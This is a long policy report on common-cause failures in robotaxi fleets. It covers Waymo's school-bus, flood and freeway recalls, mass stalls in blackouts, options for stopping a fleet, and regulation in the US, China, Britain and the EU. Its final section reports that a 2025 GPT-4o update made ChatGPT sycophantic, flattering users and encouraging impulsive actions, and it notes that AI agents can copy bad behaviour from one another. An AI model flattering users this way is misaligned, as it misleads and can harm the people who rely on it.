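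Floods depend on season and place. San Francisco gets little rain in summer, so a release could run there for months without any car reaching a flooded street. When heavy rain came on 18 November 2026, one Waymo blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but both incidents happened before it paused the service at about 11 a.m.

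Autonomous cars face new situations in each new city. As Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept encountering problems they weren't prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A test group that drives only in Phoenix can't show how the same software behaves on a steep street in fog.

The number of relevant encounters is a better measure than miles driven. If the software fails at one stopped school bus in 1,000, the test cars need about 3,000 such encounters for a 95% chance of at least one failure. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo already measures compliance with some traffic rules per encounter. An operator could go further by delaying a wider release until the test group had encountered enough school buses, work zones and flooded roads. For situations that don't occur at that time of year, the operator would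 have to rely on recordings, simulation and closed courses, or keep the new software out of those situations until it had better evidence.

### Testing the fleet as a whole

Some defects can't appear in a small test group, however long it drives. In the earlier blackout example, 1,000 cars overwhelmed 70 remote assistants. If only 200 cars had been running the software that requested confirmations, they would have used about 57% of the staff's capacity. Hardly any car would have waited, so a staged rollout could have gone through a real blackout without revealing the problem.

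Real experience can mislead an operator in the same way. Waymo said its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages, according to IoT Insider. But those outages had presumably not pushed the staff to their limit.

An operator can look for this kind of failure without blocking any streets. Engineers could simulate a blackout by putting the whole fleet on a digital map of the city, turning off the traffic lights and letting the cars' software generate requests. They would then vary the number of assistants and the time each answer takes, and see how many cars stop and where. In a live drill, the operator could send the same simulated requests to the real staff while other employees call the emergency hotline, to test whether people and phone systems perform as the simulation assumes.

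To test how cars handle losing the cloud, engineers could disconnect a few of them on a closed course and check that each one finds a safe place to stop. They could then repeat this with larger groups, first in simulation and later perhaps in a depot. The test would include restoring the connection, because thousands of cars reconnecting at once could overload the servers again. Internet companies similarly shut down parts of their own systems on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working.

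The most useful tests would combine failures, as a real earthquake would. But a fleet simulation still differs from reality. If engineers assume that every remote assistant answers in 30 seconds, or that drivers leave room for a stopped robotaxi to pull over, the simulation may make the fleet look safer than it is.

Operators have published very little about such tests. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo's safety analysis covers remote assistance, and they mention separate reviews of whether the company is ready to run the service and manage incidents, but they do not describe a simulated blackout or cloud outage. Waymo also sets targets for how often its cars stop improperly or get stranded, and takes the planned fleet size into account, but an average rate does not show whether many cars get stuck at the same time.

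After the blackout, Waymo promised better emergency procedures and broader training for first responders, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo may well have run its own simulations, but neither it nor any other operator seems to have published the results of a fleet-wide test. A researcher with a forthcoming law review article told Smart Cities Dive that regulators should require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. The most useful results for a city would be how many cars stopped, how long they stayed stopped and how many assistants were on duty.

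## What limits the harm once a defect is on the road?

Some defects will get through every test, and the harm they do depends on how the operator responds. The operator has to notice the problem, judge whether the whole fleet is at risk, restrict where or when the cars drive, fix the software and confirm that the fix works, though the order can vary. Waymo has sometimes restricted its cars within a day, before it knew the cause, and at other times has kept them running until new software was ready.

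| Failure | Known events | Restriction | Software correction | Next known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | From 22 September 2025 | None known | 5–17 November 2025 | 1 December 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | In development when Waymo filed the recall | 20 May 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (spring) | 18 May 2026 | 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 | October 2026 |
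| Entering closed freeway lanes (autumn) | 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 11 November, by order of California | In development when Waymo filed the recall | None known |

### Noticing and judging

How fast an operator notices a defect depends largely on whether the failure leaves obvious evidence. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo into Salado Creek on 20 April 2026, which nobody could overlook. But a car that illegally passes a school bus usually finishes its trip undamaged, and nothing prompts it to request help if its software classifies the manoeuvre as correct. The operator then has to search its records for behaviour that the software did not flag, or wait for somebody else to film it.

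Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because school buses there have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars. School districts could fit cameras before robotaxis arrive. Koopman also asks whether other companies would discover such violations themselves before anyone posted them on social media.

The operator must then judge whether an event is isolated or the first sign of a fault in every car. In Phoenix, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review nine days after the first car drove past ramp closure signs, and by then the same thing had happened five more times. An operator could instead assume that any serious failure affects the whole fleet until it has evidence otherwise. This would cause some false alarms, but it makes sense when all the cars run the same software.

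Restricting the cars first also makes a slow recall decision less dangerous. According to Waymo, its Safety Board met on 1 June to review the cars that had entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, asked for more information and took another week to decide on a recall. The extra week probably added little risk, because the company had already restricted freeway driving.

### How the flood restrictions worked, and how they failed

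The flood recall, number 26E026, addressed a fault in which a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected possibly impassable water. On the day of the San Antonio event, Waymo added weather-related limits and changed the cars' maps to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. All 3,791 vehicles had these changes the same day, according to NHTSA. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

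The restriction was quick to apply because it needed no new driving software. But every car still had the fault, so Waymo had to know in advance which roads would flood. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It added that such alerts are only one of the things it monitors. The company did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

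The Atlanta flood exposed a weakness in Waymo's interim remedy, which consisted of map changes and tighter operating limits. Waymo was still developing the permanent software remedy, so the flood did not test it, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* is misleading when it calls this the failure of a software patch.

Waymo then imposed a much broader restriction by suspending service in whole cities. By 21 May it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio had been paused since late April. Four days later, Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six. Suspending service across a city avoids the need to predict which streets will flood, but it also prevents many trips that would have been safe.

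Waymo returned to Atlanta before the end of May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC (2026) that this was premature and that companies should first have to show they can drive safely in bad weather. Waymo said it aimed to resume "as soon as it's safe and reliable", which doesn't specify how it decides when that is.

It is still unclear whether the final remedy worked, or whether Waymo had installed it before the next serious flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several robotaxis caused traffic jams in the city because they could not get through flooded streets. These jams do not prove that a remedy failed, because the recall covered only faster roads, and a car that stops at the edge of deep water has avoided the danger described in the recall, even if it blocks the street. To judge the remedy,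 an outsider would need to know how often the updated cars detected deep water and how often they drove into it.

### Austin's request and the criteria for standing down

Austin's school district could not restrict the cars itself, so in November 2025 it asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours. It made the request because of 19 recorded illegal passes, some of which happened after Waymo had said updates were in place.

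Waymo declined, for reasons that are less clear. Its public defence, as Koopman summarises it, was that the cars had improved and had been better than human drivers from the start. Waymo also had some reason for confidence, since it had finished updating the fleet only three days before the district's letter. A daily suspension would also have disrupted service more than the flood limits, because it would have removed the cars from all of Austin every school morning and afternoon, when many people presumably need a ride.

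A rough calculation shows why the choice was difficult. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 Waymo cars each drive 50 miles a day in Austin during school bus hours, or 50,000 miles in a school week. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering those miles would have about one more injury crash every seven and a half weeks than Waymo's cars. In that time, at the district's average of 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would illegally pass about 11 school buses.

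If every injury counts equally, the suspension is worthwhile only if more than about one pass in 11 would injure a child. But a child hit while on foot is likely to be hurt more badly than someone in the average injury crash. If the child's injury counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to about one pass in 110. None of the roughly 25 known passes in Austin seems to have injured anyone, but that record only rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 12% per pass. Both thresholds are below 12%, so the record can't show whether the suspension is worthwhile.

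Koopman suggested safety drivers or bus-tracking data, which could have protected the children while keeping most of the service running. As far as Koopman knows, Waymo used neither, which is harder to defend than its refusal to suspend service.

Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations once its cars are proven to be breaking a road rule that police would cite a human driver for breaking. Koopman also asks whether people outside the company should help make that decision. Waymo does not seem to have published such criteria. It restricted its cars after a single flood event but not after 19 illegal passes, perhaps because the flood restrictions were much cheaper.

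Cost is a legitimate consideration, but it shouldn't be the only one. The case for suspending service is stronger when the possible victims are outside the car, when the operator doesn't know the cause, and above all when a correction has already failed. Waymo and the district could have agreed in advance on what would trigger a suspension. For example, Waymo might have kept driving on 20 November on the condition that any further illegal pass by an updated car would automatically suspend service during school bus hours. The December passes would then have led to a suspension without another argument about whether the cars were improving.

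### Correcting the software and confirming the result

The speed of a correction depends mostly on how long engineers take to find the cause. After the May freeway incidents, Waymo took 29 days to start installing new software and 13 more to finish. The school bus correction took 44 days from the first known event to the start of the update and 12 more to finish. An operator could save time by testing the new software less, but it might then send another defect to every car. Corrections fail when engineers remove only one of several causes, as happened with Waymo's school bus correction.

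Confirming a fix takes longer, particularly if failures are rare. If Waymo's cars passed 1.5 school buses a week in Austin before the update, two weeks without a pass would have been fairly good evidence of improvement, because the chance of that at the old rate was only 5%. But to show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, the district would have needed about 20 weeks without a pass, more than half a school year. An operator that declares a defect corrected within days is therefore relying mainly on simulation and on its engineers' understanding of the cause.

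Restricting cars from a hazard also prevents them from producing evidence about how they would handle it. California's freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state imposed it despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, so another promise from the company may not be enough. Waymo could collect better evidence on closed courses, and perhaps on freeways with safety drivers, since the order concerns driverless operation. The tests would need to include many differently arranged work zones, because Waymo's June software was also supposed to have solved the problem.

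### Why stopping the whole fleet is dangerous

If a defect is serious enough, an operator may want to stop every car at once. But stopped cars are a hazard too, as the San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan outage showed.

Suppose 1,000 cars with a defect are on the road, each five miles from the end of its trip. Together they will drive another 5,000 miles. If the defect causes one crash per million miles, there is a 0.5% chance of a crash before all the trips end. Stopping the cars where they are would avoid that risk but could leave 1,000 obstacles in traffic. Even if the defect caused a crash every 10,000 miles, the operator would expect an average of only 0.5 crashes while the cars finished their trips. An immediate stop therefore makes sense only when the cars can hardly drive safely, for example because a faulty update has disabled their sensors.

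| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car cannot steer or sense reliably, or moving could injure someone | Rear-end crashes, blocked roads and stranded passengers |
| Pull over | The car can still drive a short distance, and there is a safe space nearby | Full kerbs, or a stopping place that is itself unsafe |
| Finish the trip | The defect is rare, or the rest of the route avoids the situation that triggers it | The car meets the trigger on the way |
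| Return to depot in waves | The roads are open, the batteries have enough charge and the depots have power | Congestion near the depots, or a trigger on the way back |

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023 should have stayed in its lane instead of pulling over. Pulling over is normally better for a car that has only lost its connection, but that depends on where it stops. A passenger, Knudsen, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her Waymo first got stuck during the Atlanta floods when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot.

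Letting a car finish its trip avoids leaving the passenger beside a fast road. Waymo chose this at first in the San Francisco blackout, but its cars kept encountering the traffic lights that had lost power, which caused their requests for help. The policy works much better on a Sunday for a defect in how cars respond to school buses, because a car is unlikely to encounter a school bus before the trip ends.

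Sending the cars back to their depots clears the streets, provided they don't all arrive together. Suppose there are four depots and each can admit two cars a minute, so that 1,000 cars take 125 minutes to admit. If all the cars arrive within half an hour, 760 will still be waiting outside after 30 minutes. At seven metres per car, the queue at each depot will be about 1.3 kilometres long. If the operator instead calls the cars back in waves while the others wait in legal parking spaces, the queues stay short and admitting all the cars takes no longer.

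An operator would probably combine these options. It could stop new bookings immediately, let occupied cars finish their trips, park the empty ones and then bring them back in waves. No operator seems to have published a test comparing these options, so the conditions in the table are based on past incidents and reasoning.

### Keeping the cars moving when support fails

A fleet is less likely to need an emergency stop if its cars can drive safely without a network. This is technically plausible because robotaxis already steer and brake using their own computers, but there is little public evidence of how whole fleets behave after losing contact. A disconnected car also cannot receive new restrictions, so it could enter a road that Waymo closed because of flooding after the connection dropped. Each car could treat its last set of restrictions as temporary and, once they expire, avoid roads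 that often flood.

Spare remote assistance capacity would also help, though the evidence is mostly arithmetic. In the earlier blackout example, an operator with 70 assistants needed about 200 to prevent a queue. Filling the other 130 posts around the clock would take nearly 550 full-time employees, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. On-call staff would be cheaper, but the blackout might affect them too if they live in the same city. New safeguards can also increase assistants' workload. As part of its June remedy, Waymo gave its assistants more ways to help cars in freeway work zones. This is useful for one car but creates more work for the same staff if many cars enter together.

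Answering the most urgent requests first, or triage, costs much less. In the same example, the cars would send 500 requests a minute if they all kept moving, while the staff could answer 140. If a tenth of the requests were urgent, the staff could answer those 50 almost immediately. The other cars would wait longer, and the system might misjudge urgency, since a stopped car may not detect an ambulance stuck three vehicles behind it. Waymo began ranking requests after the blackout but does not seem to have published any results.

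The evidence is better for sending one instruction to every car, at least on speed. The flood restrictions reached 3,791 vehicles in a day, without remote assistants having to handle each car separately. But Atlanta showed that a fast instruction doesn't help if the operator has the wrong information, and a mistaken instruction also reaches every car.

Electronic exclusion zones would let a city mark the area around a fire so that robotaxis avoid it automatically. The blackout showed the need for them, when a Waymo blocked a fire crew despite the city's messages. People still disagree about how well the zones would work. Cars already inside would need a safe way out, and a badly drawn zone could send hundreds of others down the same side street. The city would also have to protect the system from false orders, since anyone who could create a zone could cut off robotaxi service to a neighbourhood.

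### Simple monitors and different software

A safety monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the main driving software's decisions and can overrule them. It might forbid the car to pass a school bus with its stop arm out, or to enter water classified as impassable from sensor data. The flood recall is a good argument for such a monitor, because the car had detected the water and then made the wrong decision. A monitor could also have helped with the school bus defect, at least when the car recognised the signals.

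A monitor would help much less if a car failed to recognise a construction zone, particularly if it relied on the same sensor readings as the car. It could also stop cars unnecessarily. At one false stop per 10,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have 400 false stops a week. Every car would probably run the same monitor, so a defect in it could stop the whole fleet.

Using several software versions or suppliers in one city limits how many cars a single defect can affect. Suppose one supplier has 1,000 cars and a defect stops them all. If two suppliers had 500 cars each, with equally reliable and fully independent software, such stoppages would happen twice as often but involve half as many cars. The average number of stopped cars would be the same, but if harm grows with the square of the number of cars stopped together, the expected harm would fall by half.

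That is the best case, since separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. Diversity also helps only if the systems differ in the part that fails. Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems have different hardware, yet the flood recall and the two November recalls covered both generations. Two companies may also use the same mobile network.

Splitting a fleet between two versions also slows the discovery of rare defects. In the earlier rollout example, a fault that appears once per 10 million miles would show up about every 17 days across 4,000 cars. If only half of the cars had the fault, it would show up about every 33 days on average. Engineers would also have to test and maintain both versions. A single operator may find this too expensive to do permanently, but it could keep part of its fleet on the previous release for a few weeks after each update. If the new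 release fails, those cars can keep carrying passengers, as long as the old release doesn't have the same defect.

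## What do regulators require, and do the rules cover fleet-wide failure?

Waymo chose most of its restrictions and safeguards itself, though the law required some. Governments regulate driverless cars in two basic ways. Either an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, or the manufacturer certifies that it is safe and the government intervenes once a defect appears.

The European Union and Britain rely mainly on approval before deployment, and in July 2027 China will add national approval to the permits its cities already issue. The United States relies on correcting defects after deployment, although some states, including California, also require operating permits. Approval can stop a bad design before it hurts anybody, but it covers the software the authority examined, which the operator may replace within weeks. Correction applies to the software in use, but people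 may be at risk until somebody notices the defect.

### Recalls and crash reports in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not yet test how well an ADS drives. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. If the company denies there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall. It rarely has to order one, because most companies agree to a recall earlier, as Waymo did over the school buses.

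The law covers defects in a vehicle or its equipment that create an unreasonable safety risk. This includes software that drives a car past a stopped school bus, but the law is harder to apply to the San Francisco blackout, in which the cars followed their procedure and too few remote assistants were available to respond. NHTSA could argue that a car that waits in a junction for permission is defective. Ordering a company to employ more remote assistants would be much harder to justify under a law written for parts such as brakes and fuel tanks.

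NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes since 2021. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies reported 927 crashes in the year to June 2026. Since reporting began, 218 crashes have involved injuries, seven of them serious, and two have been fatal. These reports do not include cars that block an ambulance without touching anything, no matter how many cars are involved.

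The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate events that the crash reports miss. It determines the probable cause of the accidents it selects and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or write rules. Its work in Austin shows why a separate investigator is useful. NHTSA's recall dealt with Waymo's software, while the NTSB found that a remote assistant's wrong answer had sent a car past a school bus.

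### What Congress and NHTSA may change

Congress does not seem to have passed a law on robotaxis as of early December 2026. The main proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set federal safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill on 10 February, and that an industry group representing Waymo supports it while unions oppose it. Congress let two earlier versions lapse, and Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* says this one has the most uncertain prospects of the 12 bills the panel considered.

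Under the January draft, a company would have to write a safety case for its ADS and submit it to NHTSA, but could certify the case itself, according to Smart Cities Dive. A national database would replace the current crash reports. State and local transport agencies could use the database but could not require the same reports themselves, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. California, by contrast, has just adopted a rule that keeps crash reports compulsory in the state even if the federal government drops them.

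A separate transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, but broader rules depend on another committee. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transport bill in mid-November.

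The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to their mishaps (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and fleet operations among the possible topics. Those topics cover most of what went wrong in San Francisco and Austin, but companies don't have to follow voluntary guidance.

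### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Until April 2026, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV did not want to do either, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

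The DMV can now impose such limits itself. Under rules adopted on 28 April, it can restrict how many cars operate, where and when they drive, how fast, and in what weather, and it can require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV's November 2026 order, which kept Waymo off freeways but not city streets, was one such restriction.

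According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a new company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Waymo's fleet covers 100,000 miles in about four hours. A defect that occurs once per million miles has less than a 10% chance of appearing in that distance, so the requirement will mostly catch frequent failures. The company must also write a safety case for its hardware, software and operations. This could be a stronger check, because the DMV could ask for evidence that the staff can cope with a blackout.

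The DMV used to learn about stalled cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. The last requirement is unusual and useful because it directly covers common-cause failures.

However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Under that rule, Waymo would have had to report at most about 60 of its 1,593 stops in the blackout, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. The Public Utilities Commission's broader definition, which counted all 1,593, covers fleet-wide failure much better. The DMV's rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

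Police can also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the rules set no penalty and do not require the police to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to forward notices of its own violations. Each notice describes one car at one place, so somebody still has to recognise that notices from different cities may describe the same defect.

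### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, deals more directly with the failures during the blackout. Since 1 July 2026, it has required each operator to run a phone line that connects emergency officials to a person within 30 seconds. That person must know the vehicle's situation. Officials standing next to a car must also be able to reach someone just as quickly through the car itself.

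Answering calls within the 30-second limit should not be expensive. San Francisco's calls to Waymo during the worst five hours of the blackout totaled 156 minutes, about half of one person's time, so a few dedicated staff could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. But an operator could meet the limit while hundreds of its cars were still waiting for remote assistants, who may be on a different team from the staff answering calls.

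Emergency officials can also send the company a message that closes an area to its cars. The company must then, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to the official summary of the law posted on Plural Policy. The deadline applies only to giving the instruction, so a disconnected or trapped car may still not leave in time. The message should at least help keep more cars from arriving.

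There is little public evidence on whether the companies comply. The holiday traffic jam in the Presidio, three days after the duties began, and the November floods were both chances to measure compliance, but neither the DMV nor any operator seems to have published response times. The DMV could settle this by requiring each company to report how long it took to answer every emergency call. Averages would hide a line's failure on one critical evening if it was fast the rest of the year.

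### China after the Wuhan outage

China responded to the Wuhan outage by halting expansion across the robotaxi industry. On 14 April 2026, two weeks after Baidu's cars stalled, the industry ministry said it had ordered local authorities to inspect their own road tests and correct any problems (Reuters, *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests*, 2026). By the end of the month, regulators had also suspended new permits, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing cars on the road.

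Bloomberg reported on 24 July that the safety review had ended in late June and that some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again (*China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, The Star, 2026). One of the first permits allowed the company Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen.

A pause on growth limits how many cars the next failure can affect, and it gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But it does nothing about the cars already in service, which may have the same weakness. The government lifted the pause without publishing the cause of the outage, so outsiders can't tell whether the review fixed it.

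The more lasting change is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on 30 July and effective from 1 July 2027. An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it can't continue. Regulators will review the company's safety management and documents, and an outside body will test the vehicle (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, 2026). The safety management system must also cover software updates and accident response (Xiao and Ge, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

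TechNode reports that the final standard also covers remote assistance. If the standard kept the June draft's requirement for an onboard fallback, China will have the most direct rule anywhere against a repeat of the Wuhan incident.

Shanghai already has more specific rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI. Since 30 October, companies that run driverless test and demonstration cars there have had to send someone to a stalled car within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per car or, with special permission, one for every three cars.

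In the earlier blackout example, the looser ratio would require at least 333 people on duty for 1,000 cars, well above the roughly 200 needed to prevent a queue. But filling those posts around the clock would take about 1,400 full-time employees, which would remove much of the saving from driverless cars. The 15-minute rule is easy to meet when one car stalls, but more than 100 stalled in Wuhan, and a company might have needed nearly that many crews to reach them all in time.

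### European, British and UN rules

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and document that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. Authorities must also approve the vehicle's cybersecurity and software updates under two UN regulations, R155 and R156, which came into force in 2021 and have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

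R155 requires the manufacturer to identify and manage cyber risks from development until the cars are retired. R156 requires the manufacturer to follow a controlled process for updates, record which vehicles receive which version, and check whether a change affects the vehicle's approval. R156 does not require updates to be released in stages. Neither regulation applies to Waymo in the United States, but China has had its own mandatory standards on both subjects since January 2026.

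In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require a safety case, a safety management system, credible tests and continuous monitoring of cars in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted two versions of the rules. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation 185, will accept each other's approvals. The United States and China voted for the second, a global technical regulation that takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

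Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will become law unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. A UN official expects it to become law in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The text has little on shared dependencies. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", which means disabling the ADS from a distance (GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). In October Britain suggested possible requirements for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive, and the European Commission proposed that every manufacturer have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Those two ideas would cover the San Francisco incident and probably the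 one in Wuhan. But they are only working papers, and the timetable for amendments runs to January 2029.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and the company behind the automated driving system stays responsible for how it drives. Vehicles with no one on board who can take over will also need a licensed operator. Licensing suits fleets because the regulator can examine the operator's staff and procedures separately from the car. But much depends on the detailed regulations. In 2025 the government planned to allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

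### Which kinds of flaw do the rules reach?

| Rule | Latent defects | Shared dependencies | Exploitable weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recalls | Yes, once somebody finds the defect | Only if the vehicle itself is defective | Yes, as with the Jeep in 2015 |
| US crash reports | Only after a crash | No | Only after a crash |
| California's permits and AB 1777 | Safety case and testing before deployment, restrictions afterwards | Emergency line, closed areas and training of remote staff, but no staffing minimum | Industry cybersecurity standards |
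| China's 2027 standard | Approval, outside tests and reviews of the company | Provisions on remote assistance | Separate standard already in force |
| UN R155 and R156 | Control of the update process | Security of connected services, not staffing | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 (expected January 2027) | Safety case and monitoring | Recovery plan only proposed | Mostly left to R155 |

Regulators have the most tools against latent defects, but these tools work better after a failure than before it. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 came from its own engineers through the proper channel, so a rule like R156 would probably have allowed it. None of the rules in the table seems to require a staged rollout.

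The largest gap is in shared dependencies, such as mobile networks and teams of remote assistants, because most of the rules regulate the vehicle itself. California requires remote assistants to have training and a driving licence (a foreign one is enough), but it does not set how many must be on duty or how quickly they must respond when a car needs help.

All the main markets have cybersecurity rules except the United States, which has none at federal level. NHTSA instead offers voluntary guidance and can order a recall if a weakness makes the cars unsafe. Cybersecurity rules mostly concern hacking, so they would not have stopped Walz's prank.

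### Operators' objections

Companies object most strongly to different rules in different places. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the bill partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. This is a good argument for uniform rules on vehicle design, since no manufacturer wants to build a different car for each state, but it is much weaker for emergency lines and closed areas, which depend on local fire departments anyway. If the SELF DRIVE Act overrides state law on those subjects without replacing it, the United States will lose its only binding rules on the failures seen in San Francisco.

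Requiring approval could also delay corrections. If an authority had taken 30 days to approve Waymo's school bus update, the cars would have received about six more citations in that time, at that autumn's rate. The same review might have stopped the faulty release, but only if the authority's engineers had found an interaction that Waymo's tests missed. A sensible compromise would let a company install an urgent safety correction immediately and have the authority review it afterwards. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how a company manages its AI so that each update to an AI model doesn't need a new approval, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

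Operators may also resist disclosure, as Waymo did when it first treated its stoppage figures as trade secrets. Competitors might learn from such figures how many assistants a fleet needs, for example. But Waymo later published its figures without obvious damage, and the city could not have judged the event without them.

### Who pays?

After an ordinary crash in the United States, an injured person can claim from the operator or its insurer, and from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Waymo both develops the ADS and operates the fleet, so a victim usually doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

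In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance confirming victims' right to claim compensation from the producer or seller of a defective vehicle. The guidance also allows courts to demand the vehicle's driving data, which matters because the company usually holds the best evidence. A draft traffic law would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations unless it can prove the ADS was not involved.

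Insurance works less well if many cars crash for the same reason, because insurers rely on few customers claiming at once. California has long required each company to show that it can pay $5 million in claims, but a fleet-wide failure that killed ten people could cost far more. Alphabet could presumably afford that, but a small operator might go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

When a mass stoppage causes no injuries, most of the losses fall on people who have no legal claim. Courts rarely award compensation for delay alone, and many US courts have held that a city can't charge a wrongdoer for ordinary emergency services unless a statute allows it. In the blackout, the city paid the firefighters who moved the cars and the dispatchers who waited on hold, and passengers on blocked public transport lost time. If a patient had died in the delayed ambulance, the family could have sued,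 but it would have had to prove that the robotaxi, and not the blackout itself, caused the death.

A city or state could instead charge operators for the time their cars block a lane. At a hypothetical $10 a minute, Waymo's 1,593 stops would have cost it at least $32,000, far less than the wages of the 130 extra assistants in the earlier example. A rate that rose with the number of cars stopped at once would better reflect the harm and give the company a reason to pay for spare capacity. It would also give the company a reason to program its cars to keep driving when unsure, so the charge should not apply to a car that stops because moving could hurt someone.

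## Does the same pattern appear in AI systems other than cars?

Chatbots, household robots and security software also run as many copies of one system, and each has had a well-documented failure that resembles those of the robotaxi fleets. Copies of AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, which hardly happens with cars.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update led only one in a million of them to make a harmful decision, that would be 500 people a week.

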